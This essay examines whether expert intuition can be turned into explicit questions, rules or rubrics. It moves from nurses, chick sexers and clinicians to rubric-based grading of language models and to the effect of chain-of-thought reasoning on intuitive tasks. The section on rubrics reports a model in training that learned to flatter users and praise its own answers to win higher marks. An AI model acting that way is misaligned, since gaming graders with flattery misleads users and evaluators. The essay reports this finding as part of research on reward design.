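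Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, reports in more detail a similar project on necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of a baby's bowel and is fatal in 20 to 40% of cases. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature gut. Militello's team interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five with one to three years in neonatal intensive care, for up to two hours each. They asked each nurse to describe a case where she or he had correctly suspected the disease, then a false alarm and a missed case. The timelines of these cases contained 117 points at which a nurse's assessment had shifted. The team recorded the cues and the nurse's level of worry at each point.

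Sorting the cues by level of worry produced an order that the textbooks lacked. The textbooks listed early and late signs together and said little about the rest of the baby, whereas the nurses also watched for changes in colour, activity and breathing. Militello condensed their strategies into three rules:

- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling abdomen or traces of blood in the stool, make the nurse watch for more.
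- Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection usually make the nurse call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, makes the nurse call a doctor at once.

These rules would convert easily into leaf questions, and a person with no feel for sick babies could count the answers. But Militello did not test whether such a person would detect the disease, or how often the nurses themselves were right. Surprisingly, the newer nurses used much the same strategies as the veterans. Militello suggests that two years may be enough to learn them. Or the veterans may have been better in ways the interviews did not reveal. Without a measure of accuracy, we can't tell which explanation is right.

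### The chick sexers

Telling the sex of day-old chicks is a cleaner test, because the right answers can be known for certain. Egg producers want to remove the males before paying to feed them, but the outward differences between the sexes take weeks to appear. In the 1920s Japanese specialists found that they could sex chicks on the first day by opening the vent and looking at a pinhead-sized bump inside it, called the "bead". A professional sorts around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy and looks at each one for about half a second.

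Chicken sexing became a favourite example of knowledge that nobody can put into words. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes a sexer's colleague as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Philosophers took an interest because this looked like knowledge without reasons to support it. Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2018) still called the sexers' accuracy a riddle.

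*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) went a long way towards explaining how experts tell male chicks from females. Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognise objects, had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over 18 photographs, nine of males and nine of females, without seeing the difference. He and Maggie Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the genital bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Some sexers had already been calling males "round" and females "pointy". Carlson agreed with a sketch of the difference.

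The sketch became a one-page instruction sheet. The instructions were to find two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A round shape there, like a ball or a watermelon, meant the chick was male, while a flat shape, or one pointed like an upside-down pine tree, meant it was female. Students and lecturers with no experience of chicks judged the 18 photographs, and half of them then spent about a minute with the sheet before judging the same photographs in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while the accuracy of the others, who got no sheet, fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72%.

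The novices' pattern of mistakes was more informative than their total scores. Before instruction, the difficulty of each photograph for novices had a correlation of only 0.21 with its difficulty for professionals. After the novices spent a minute reading the instruction sheet, the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the sheet described much of what the professionals looked for. This is probably the best evidence so far that people can replace part of a supposedly inexpressible intuition with a question such as "Does the bead bulge?"

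The students' scores don't show that they could have done the job. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting the scores by how often each type occurs in real flocks raises the professionals' to 84% and the students' to 90%, but the professionals reported about 99.4% at their best with live birds. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that photographs put the professionals at a disadvantage, since a sexer who is unsure about a live chick can squeeze and release the bead to see its shape change. In one photograph, the camera angle made a female's hollow bead look like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. The students also had no time limit and no birds to handle. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so the students' score may overstate how well the rule works.

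The last few per cent of accuracy matter a great deal in a hatchery. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its chick sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 99.4% accuracy, a professional would earn just under $8 per thousand chicks, while a student at 90% would owe the hatchery about $26. The professionals said they reached 95% after two or three months, but needed between two and six years, at roughly a million birds a year, to reach their peak and learn all the rare types. One spoke of 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think a sexer identifies a rare chick's type and then uses whatever feature matters for that type. They suggest that an album of labelled pictures could speed up the learning. Such an album could also be used with a tree of smaller questions, but somebody would first have to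 collect examples of the rare types.

### What the questions miss, and who has to ask them

Horsey argues that judgments which feel as if they are made at a single glance still depend on separate cues. Bird-watchers, for example, recognise distant birds by an overall impression they call "jizz", and usually cannot list what goes into it. A crowd once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz no one recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a common species without its tail. The missing tail had changed the overall impression, so the tail must normally contribute to it.

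Interviewers mostly come away with a list of cues, together with the aims of the task, the order in which an expert considers things and the mistakes that beginners make. They have more trouble finding out how much each cue counts. Militello's rules count the signs of infection, but do not specify how much swelling is worrying or whether it should worry a nurse more than a change in colour. Researchers who want these weights often estimate them statistically from an expert's past judgments instead of asking the expert. Militello's list also includes the "look of the baby". Used as a leaf question, this would still require the expert's intuition, just as asking a grandmaster who stands better would.

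Fine distinctions are also hard to pass on, because people are slow and unreliable at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. An expert who relied on slight differences in curvature might be able to say so, but a novice asked to judge them would often get it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar's question avoids this problem because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, and people quickly tell a bulge from a hollow. The researchers give a similar rule for the seven tank models in their example, where a turret with a completely rounded back means the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact. Timing and touch are even harder to pass on in writing. The surgeons rarely explained how to carry out an action, and reading instructions doesn't give a novice the touch needed to squeeze a chick correctly.

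Klein and MacGregor doubted more generally that breaking expertise into component skills could explain it, even though their own method produces lists of cues. They compared it to trying to explain fluent speech with rules of grammar and pronunciation. They also thought expertise shows mainly in unusual cases, where Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet was weakest. Both points are reasons to doubt a tree that works only from the list. The chick experiment weakens both points, though, because a single component accounted for most of the pattern in the professionals' mistakes.

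Questioning experts takes skill and time. Klein and MacGregor warn that the best experts may be too busy to take part or uncomfortable talking about their work, and that experts may avoid contradicting each other in front of colleagues. Horsey recounts that when Britain needed aircraft spotters in 1940, it had some superb amateurs, but they did not know how they had acquired their skill or how to pass it on, and the training centres had to proceed partly by trial and error. A modern procedure for assessing surgeons, the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, has two to four experts break an operation into phases and steps from video, then allows about a month for a workshop on the knowledge each step requires. The cognitive task analysis interviews begin only after that workshop.

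Neither Carlson nor Biederman could have written the chick-sexing sheet alone. Carlson knew where to look, and Biederman knew which kinds of shape people find easy to tell apart. A tree of people who had never sexed a chick and could not consult Carlson would have started with only the photographs, which is all Biederman had during the years when he could not see the difference.

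## Can rules, formulas and checklists replace expert judgment?

Psychologists can estimate the weights missing from Militello's list of warning signs without asking anyone for them. Suppose a nurse rates their worry about each of 100 babies from 1 to 10, and an assistant scores three cues for every baby from 0 to 3: swelling of the abdomen (*s*), change in colour (*c*) and pauses in breathing (*b*). A computer then finds the weights that come closest to the nurse's ratings, by making the squared errors as small as possible. With made-up but plausible numbers, the result might be:

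worry = 1 + 1.5*s* + 1.0*c* + 0.5*b*

A baby with moderate swelling, normal colour and a few pauses (scored 2, 0, 1) gets 4.5. A baby with no swelling, very poor colour and more pauses (scored 0, 3, 2) gets 5, so the second baby is slightly more worrying. Statisticians call this a linear model of the judge, and anyone who can score the three cues can use it. It adds up the weighted cues, and each cue's score counts the same whatever the others are.

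### Clinicians against copies of themselves

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found that linear models built to imitate clinicians' judgments were, on average, slightly more accurate than the clinicians themselves. The 29 clinicians had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg built a model of each clinician. The clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models. The models were generally still more accurate when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

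The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A clinician may judge two nearly identical patients differently, while the model keeps the clinician's general policy and applies it the same way every time. A simple equation connects the two:

*r* = *mc* + *k*

Here *r* is the judge's accuracy, *m* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's, and *k* is what the judge gains from valid knowledge that the formula cannot express. In Goldberg's data *c* was about 0.77, so *mc* comes to 0.24 and *k* to 0.04. The clinicians did know something that was not in the formula, but departing from it lowered their accuracy by 0.07 and raised it by only 0.04.

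Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, went further and threw out the judge's weights as well. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights are the best ones for predicting the outcome, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as a model of the judge or a decision to count every cue equally. He compared the methods on several tasks, including these three (the figures are correlations with the outcome):

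| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the last two rows, equal weights did better than fitted ones because the fitted weights came from small samples. The statistician Howard Wainer likewise concluded that equal weights are rarely much worse than fitted weights and frequently better. Part of the reason is that totals can be highly correlated even when their weights differ. For example, if the three cues in the nurse's formula vary equally and independently, totals with weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0.93 with totals that count each cue once.

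One of Dawes's formulas predicts that a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, reports that all 12 unhappy couples in one set of data argued more often, while 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often. The samples are tiny, but the example shows that even a simple formula can depend on expertise, because someone had to choose the two cues and know which one counts against the marriage.

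Most research on this question compares experts with formulas whose weights were fitted to outcomes. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in all of them. By the 1990s there were 136, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the expert. A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, perhaps because a vivid conversation gives them more information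 to weigh inconsistently.

### What the pathologists saw

In most of these comparisons, someone had already recorded the patient's condition as numbers. A 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn is more useful here because the experts supplied the numbers themselves. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated separate features of the tissue, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn could compare both kinds of rating with how long each person had lived. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with survival, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the ratings of separate features did predict survival.

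So the pathologists had seen something that mattered on the slides, but lost it when they combined their observations into an overall judgment. The comparison was not quite fair to them, though, because Einhorn fitted his formula to the survival times, whereas a pathologist who reads a slide may never learn how long the patient lived. The pathologists were also rating severity rather than predicting months of life. Slides also provide limited information. *Hodgkin's Disease* (Colby, Hoppe and Warnke, 1982) analysed 659 patients at Stanford and found that age, the stage of the disease and the treatment mattered more than the look of the tissue.

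The formula replaced only the last step of the pathologists' work, which was combining their ratings into an overall judgment. Rating a feature of the tissue takes a trained eye, and nothing in the study suggests that a layperson could have done it. One of the first contests of this kind also relied on human judgment. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which prisoners would break parole by counting the factors in their favour, but some of those factors were impressions, such as whether a prisoner was a "ne'er-do-well". Einhorn showed that arithmetic can replace the person who combines the answers at the top of a question tree, but experts still had to answer the leaf questions. In concept bottleneck models, a machine answers the leaf questions too, by predicting named features from an image, and then predicts a diagnosis from those features.

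### Rules from interviews

A formula with fitted weights needs a record of past cases with known outcomes. In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems tried to do without such records by interviewing specialists and writing down their reasoning as rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford built to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. One of its several hundred rules was that an organism was probably *Bacteroides* if it was rod-shaped, did not take up a certain stain and grew without oxygen.

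Each rule carried a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, and the number came from an expert's sense of the matter. If two rules pointed to the same organism with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as follows:

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues had eight outside specialists assess treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had recommended them. They rated the program MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, and those of five infectious-disease experts on the Stanford faculty between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time. Ten cases can't establish that the program was better than the faculty, but it clearly performed at a similar level. It also depended on a doctor or technician to look through the microscope and type in what they saw.

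MYCIN never went into routine use, and the approach proved hard to extend. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. Interviewing experts was slow for the same reasons as with surgeons and chick sexers. In a large set of rules, a new rule could also change the effect of old ones, so somebody had to check it against the rest.

Pathfinder, a later system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, shows how much work it takes to handle such interactions. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1992) reports that it covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 features that pathologists can easily recognise. One version treated the features as independent of each other once the disease is known, which simplifies the mathematics but counts the same evidence twice when two features tend to occur together. The other version represented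 those dependencies, and the evaluation found that this was worth the extra work. An expert needed about 40 hours to settle the vocabulary and structure, and about 40 more to supply roughly 14,000 probabilities. That is manageable for a specialist, and far less than the thousands of hours it might take to extract a chess master's patterns.

### When adding up should fail

A linear model with *n* cues needs *n* weights. Letting every pair of cues interact adds *n*(*n* − 1)/2 more, and giving every combination its own meaning takes 2ⁿ values, even when each cue is only present or absent. For Goldberg's 11 questionnaire scores, that is 11 weights, 55 pairs and 2,048 combinations. His 861 patients are plenty for estimating 11 weights but far too few for learning 2,048 separate meanings. A clinician who tries to read the whole pattern has the same problem, usually with fewer patients and without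 finding out what happened to many of them. Under these conditions, most of the patterns people think they see are noise, and someone who just adds up the cues will do better.

Chess is very different from the tasks in the research on clinicians. Its cues interact constantly, so a bishop that is strong on e3 may be nearly useless on h7. Feedback is also plentiful, and the searchless network that reached grandmaster level learned from about 15 billion engine evaluations. Programmers wrote additive formulas for chess positions by hand for decades, but trained networks overtook them. That research gives no reason to expect otherwise, because the psychologists worked almost entirely on problems with at most a few dozen cues and a lot of irreducible uncertainty.

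Adding up the evidence also fails when one rare fact overrides everything else. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does nearly every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. But experts see such exceptions too often. If they overrode the formula only when they were right to, *k* in the equation above would be larger than it was for Goldberg's clinicians.

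A question tree can do more than add up answers. Its questions can include whether the professor is able to walk, or whether two features of a biopsy usually go together. Interactions therefore don't stop a tree from passing the reach test, but somebody has to know which interactions to ask about, and Pathfinder's builders got that knowledge from an expert.

### Marking a machine's answers item by item

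Developers of language models can automatically check a model's answer to a sum, but not its advice to a worried parent. To grade such advice, they have recently returned to checklists, such as rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, which a grader applies one at a time. Each criterion works as a leaf question about the answer.

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest effort of this kind in medicine. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped build the benchmark, which contains 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for particular conversations, such as whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the points it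 earns, minus penalties, divided by the maximum possible. Leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst answers to a given question scored about a third lower than their typical ones.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train a model as well as to grade it. They had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, with a good answer in view as a guide. A second language model then marked the trainee's attempts, and the trainee learned to produce answers that got higher marks. With *w* for the weight of a criterion and *c* for whether the answer meets it (1 or 0), the reward is:

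*r* = Σ*wc* / Σ*w*

Training a model with rubrics is like using the nurse's formula, but with a different set of cues for every question. On HealthBench, a model trained only on marks out of ten scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics raised the score to 35.9% when a language model wrote them after seeing a good answer, and to 34.8% when physicians wrote them. The score fell to 32.0% when the language model wrote the rubrics without seeing a good answer, so the method still depended on an outside source of expertise. HealthBench also marks by rubric, which somewhat favours the method. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain over training on marks alone was at most 7% in relative terms.

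Gunjal and colleagues found that dropping the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others did no harm (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), as Dawes would have predicted. But they got better results when the judge model read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark than when they combined the criteria in a weighted sum. In the older research, that kind of overall judgment repeatedly lost to formulas.

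One example from Gunjal and colleagues suggests why. A man's blood is dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A standard calculation gives 780 units, but the safe course is to start with about 150. The rubric has seven criteria, including the calculation, the safe dose, an explanation of why to correct the problem only in part, and a warning about the risks of going too fast. An answer that recommends 500 units but gets everything else right fails only one criterion. Under the weights they used, that criterion is worth 1.0 of 5.3 points, so the answer scores 81% for advice that might kill the patient. A judge who reads the answer as a whole can treat the dose as decisive. That makes for a better reward, but it does worse on the understanding test because nobody can inspect how the judge weighed the criteria.

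A model in training will find such gaps in a rubric if exploiting them raises its score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues described a model that learned to open with praise for the user's question and to add remarks about how good its own answer was. They had to write another rubric to penalise this. A subtler problem is that checklists reward answers that mention the most. Physicians who wrote answers for HealthBench without help scored below the models. The models' advice may have been better, but they also write at length and leave little out, which helps satisfy a list of criteria whether or not it helps a patient.

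Some evidence suggests that rubric scores follow experts' overall preferences. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made deliberately worse copies, and had judge models of different sizes score both. Every judge picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved the most. But spotting a deliberately worsened copy is easier than choosing between two ordinary answers, and none of the judged answers came from a model trained against the rubric.

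Rubrics have spread regardless. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes developers who use them even for problems with checkable answers, to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) build rubrics with guidance from subject experts to train AI agents.

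### Can a rubric convey taste?

Research proposals are harder to mark than medical advice, because nobody knows in advance what a good one should contain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can tell good proposals from bad ones. A model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

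Researchers working alone agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only judgments in which a researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%.

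Nineteen language models then tried to predict the researchers' choices. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time with the researchers' rubric and 46% without it, so the rubric closed nearly half of its gap to the human experts. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about as much, rising from 40% to 55%, but most of the others gained far less. The rubric helped 15 of the 19, but on average it raised their scores only from 47% to 52%, which is still about what guessing would achieve. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and even Fable 5's improvement could be partly luck. Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, the month after Fable 5, scored 51% and 48%.

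Writing a criterion down evidently doesn't ensure that whoever reads it will apply it. Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' failures to one instruction. They had told the researchers not to mark proposals on how well they answered the question, since all the proposals answered it well enough. The models were given the same instruction and often didn't follow it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on which one answered it better. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions right, but only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

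Much of the rubric also relies on the reader's judgment. It gives practical facts, such as a project's length and budget, and describes a 5 as the sort of idea an experienced full-time researcher would have. To reach an overall score, the researchers were to average the merits of the research question and the plan, unless one mattered more in that area of research. Telling when this exception applies requires knowing the area. In the recorded discussions, 21% of the disagreements were about how to value or combine importance, novelty and the chance of success.

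Baig and colleagues also tried showing the models examples of the researchers' scores and comments. This helped some models and hurt others, and many seemed to pick up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A commenter under the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and that the models could not search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time. But in practice, researchers rely on taste under similar time limits, when they have to decide which of many ideas deserves a closer look.

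The largest source of disagreement, at 23%, was what the researchers expected to happen, such as whether a technique would still work in a new setting. A rubric can include this question, but to answer it the reader needs to have seen, or at least read about, many techniques that failed in new settings.

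## Does reasoning in words help or hurt intuitive tasks?

A grader using a rubric has to put a judgment into words before giving a score, and psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse once they start describing or explaining. The best-known example is recognizing faces. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some viewers then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. When both groups tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight, those who had described him succeeded about 25 percentage points less often. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

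The original groups were small, and Schooler (2014) himself later called the finding "sometimes difficult to replicate". Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) resolved much of the doubt in their *Registered Replication Report*. By mistake, their first protocol had people write the description straight after the video and then spend 20 minutes on a crossword before the line-up. Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 7). Twenty-two teams then repeated the experiment with the crossword first and the description just before the line-up, as in the original study. This time accuracy fell by 16 points (12 to 20), and every team found a drop.

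The effect is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing and may not be caused by damage to memory. Among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely to answer that he wasn't there and less likely to accuse someone else. Writing a description may have made them more cautious rather than damaged their memory, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations because every line-up included the robber.

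Explaining can also do harm when the material is easy to describe. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorise that the red one was a Dax. One type also suited cold climates and the other warm ones, but for some participants two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern. After each answer, half the people explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to its type, and the other half said aloud whatever they were thinking.

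When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers failed to get all ten vehicles right within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of the other group. Both groups talked, so talking alone can't account for the gap. The explainers learned more about the climate pattern but less about the colours, which they needed. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers were if anything slightly faster.

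### Six tasks for language models

A language model writes text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. At first users had to request this, for instance by adding "think step by step" to a question. Developers now train many models to do it by default, and users can often choose how much the model reasons.

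Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether this reasoning hurts models on the same tasks where thinking in words hurts people. They took six kinds of task from psychology, built much larger versions of them, and compared answers with and without reasoning. All the models they tested date from 2024. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that took part in all six:

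| Task | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Does this string of letters fit the grammar? | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Which of these five faces is the same person? | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Rounds needed to learn ten vehicles, with exceptions | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Do these two statements contradict each other? | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| How much water should go in the second cup? | 38% | 40% |
| Which of four flats is best, when one clearly is? | 80% | 87% |

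For the first task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 random grammars like those Reber had used with people. The model saw 15 legal strings from a grammar and then judged 44 new ones, half of them legal, for a total of 4,400 problems. The researchers made each illegal string by changing one letter of a legal one. Most other models also did worse with reasoning, though by less than GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7% and Llama 3.1 70B from 65.9% to 57.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse.

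OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a sample of the grammar problems, while GPT-4o without reasoning scored 94.0%. That gap is hard to interpret because the two models differ in more than their use of reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tried tree of thought, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and compares them. It raised GPT-4o's score with reasoning only slightly, from 62.5% to 64.6%.

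In the face task, the model saw one computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description on seven features, such as age group, eye colour and type of hair. All six models scored 2 to 14 points lower with reasoning, although one model's drop could be due to chance. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped only 3 points, to 94.8%.

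The third task closely followed the experiment with the Dax and Kez. One feature gave the right type for eight vehicles out of ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The model could see all its earlier guesses and the corrections, so it could copy the right answers. Without reasoning, GPT-4o usually got everything right by the second or third round, but with reasoning it still averaged eight out of ten after 15 rounds, the same score it would get by using only the one feature.

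Reasoning did no consistent harm on the other three tasks. People get worse at spotting a contradiction if they first try to explain how both statements could be true, but reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by about 40 points on two of the three sets of statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 5 points on the same two sets. In the cup task, people do better by imagining the cups tilting than by thinking in words. Reasoning made no clear difference to any of the five models, which did only moderately better than guessing. In the flats task, people see each fact for only a few seconds and are overwhelmed by the number of facts. A model can refer back to every fact and add them up, so reasoning mostly helped.

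Liu and colleagues chose tasks where reasoning was likely to fail, so their results don't suggest that it usually does. The results do suggest that human failures are a good guide to finding such tasks. When they drew 100,000 random samples from earlier comparisons of answers with and without reasoning, none showed as large an average drop in performance from reasoning as their own set of tasks.

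### What newer models do

Later studies have used related tasks rather than the same letter strings and faces, and their results vary a lot from model to model. Reasoning has continued to do harm most clearly in tasks that involve understanding everyday speech. Someone who hears that some students passed normally infers that not all of them did, although in strict logic "some" can include "all". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what a speaker meant by such sentences, and varied only how much each model reasoned. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning shifted the interpretation of "some", "or" or both towards the strict reading, which is logically sound but a poor guide to what people mean. GPT-5 shifted the same way by about 20 points.

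The amount of reasoning mattered too. Reasoning for 128 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) made Qwen3-8B 37 points more likely to choose the everyday meaning of "some" than it was with no reasoning. With 1,024 tokens, it became 22 points less likely. When Kou and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at successive stages and asked for an answer, they often got the everyday meaning early on and the strict one later. Reasoning had the reverse effect on DeepSeek-V4, making both versions more likely to choose the everyday meaning. It also improved Qwen3-8B's understanding of figurative language by about 11 points.

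Results on letter tasks are mixed. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a string reads the same backwards. After four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% right without reasoning and 88.6% with it, because reasoning led it to reject more genuine palindromes. Without examples, reasoning raised its score from 91.9% to 95.5%. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with or without reasoning on this task and three similar ones. DeepSeek-R1-32B, trained specifically to reason, scored over 99% on two other letter tasks, but it has no true non-reasoning mode to compare with. A palindrome has an exact definition, so these results concern slips in applying a rule more than intuition.

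Reasoning can also help by weakening an intuition. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had models match words about careers and families with names such as Ben and Julia, and ran similar tests for 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 means every match followed the stereotype, and 0 means no bias either way. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1 without reasoning. But reasoning hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3.

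Apsel and Jones expected reasoning to weaken every kind of association that models learn from the statistics of language. So they also tested neutral words that tend to appear near negative ones, such as "cause", which people often use with "damage" or "illness". They found no similar reduction for these words. The fall in social bias therefore looks more like an effect of training models to avoid stereotypes than a general loss of intuition, though the experiment didn't test that training directly.

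### Easy questions about pictures

Pictures are the clearest case where more reasoning often helps little. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and a model passes a set on the strict measure only if it answers each variant correctly four times.

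Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The two most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model classified the errors, and a second one put the share of perceptual errors at 72%. Another test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also points to counting as a weakness. Eight models had three attempts at each item, and all eight failed every attempt on 62% of the counting items, compared with 16% of items overall.

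Kelly and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions by 42.4 points, from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision by only 3.1 points, from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over all 18 models, more effort added about 30 points in logical deduction but only two in counting objects. The effect on vision varied widely between models. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 35.9% to 55.7%. There are only 51 sets of vision questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

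These failure rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. The rates also vary widely between models, so they don't mark a fixed limit on what models can perceive. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 30.5% of the vision sets at its highest setting, its successor Fable 5.2 passed 62.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2%. Moving Fable 5.2 from its lowest setting to its highest added only about four points. So far, building a better model has often improved perception more than having the same model write more about what it sees.

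### Three explanations

Perhaps language cannot carry the information. This explanation fits the face and picture tasks best, and a counting experiment supports it. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) asked models to count up to eight overlapping shapes. The models did badly when the shapes were all one colour, but significantly better when each had its own colour. A shape with its own colour can be called "the green one", so written reasoning can keep track of it. Budny and colleagues also cite evidence that the part of a model that processes images often holds enough information for such tasks, but the part that writes text fails to use it. This explanation can't account for the grammar and vehicle tasks, because letters and licence plates are already text.

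Reasoning may instead favour simple rules. In the vehicle task, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning did no harm once they told the model to match licence plates. The information could be put into words and the model could use it, but without the hint the model followed the tempting rule when it reasoned. The shift in the meaning of "some" looks similar, as the everyday meaning often comes first and a textbook definition then replaces it.

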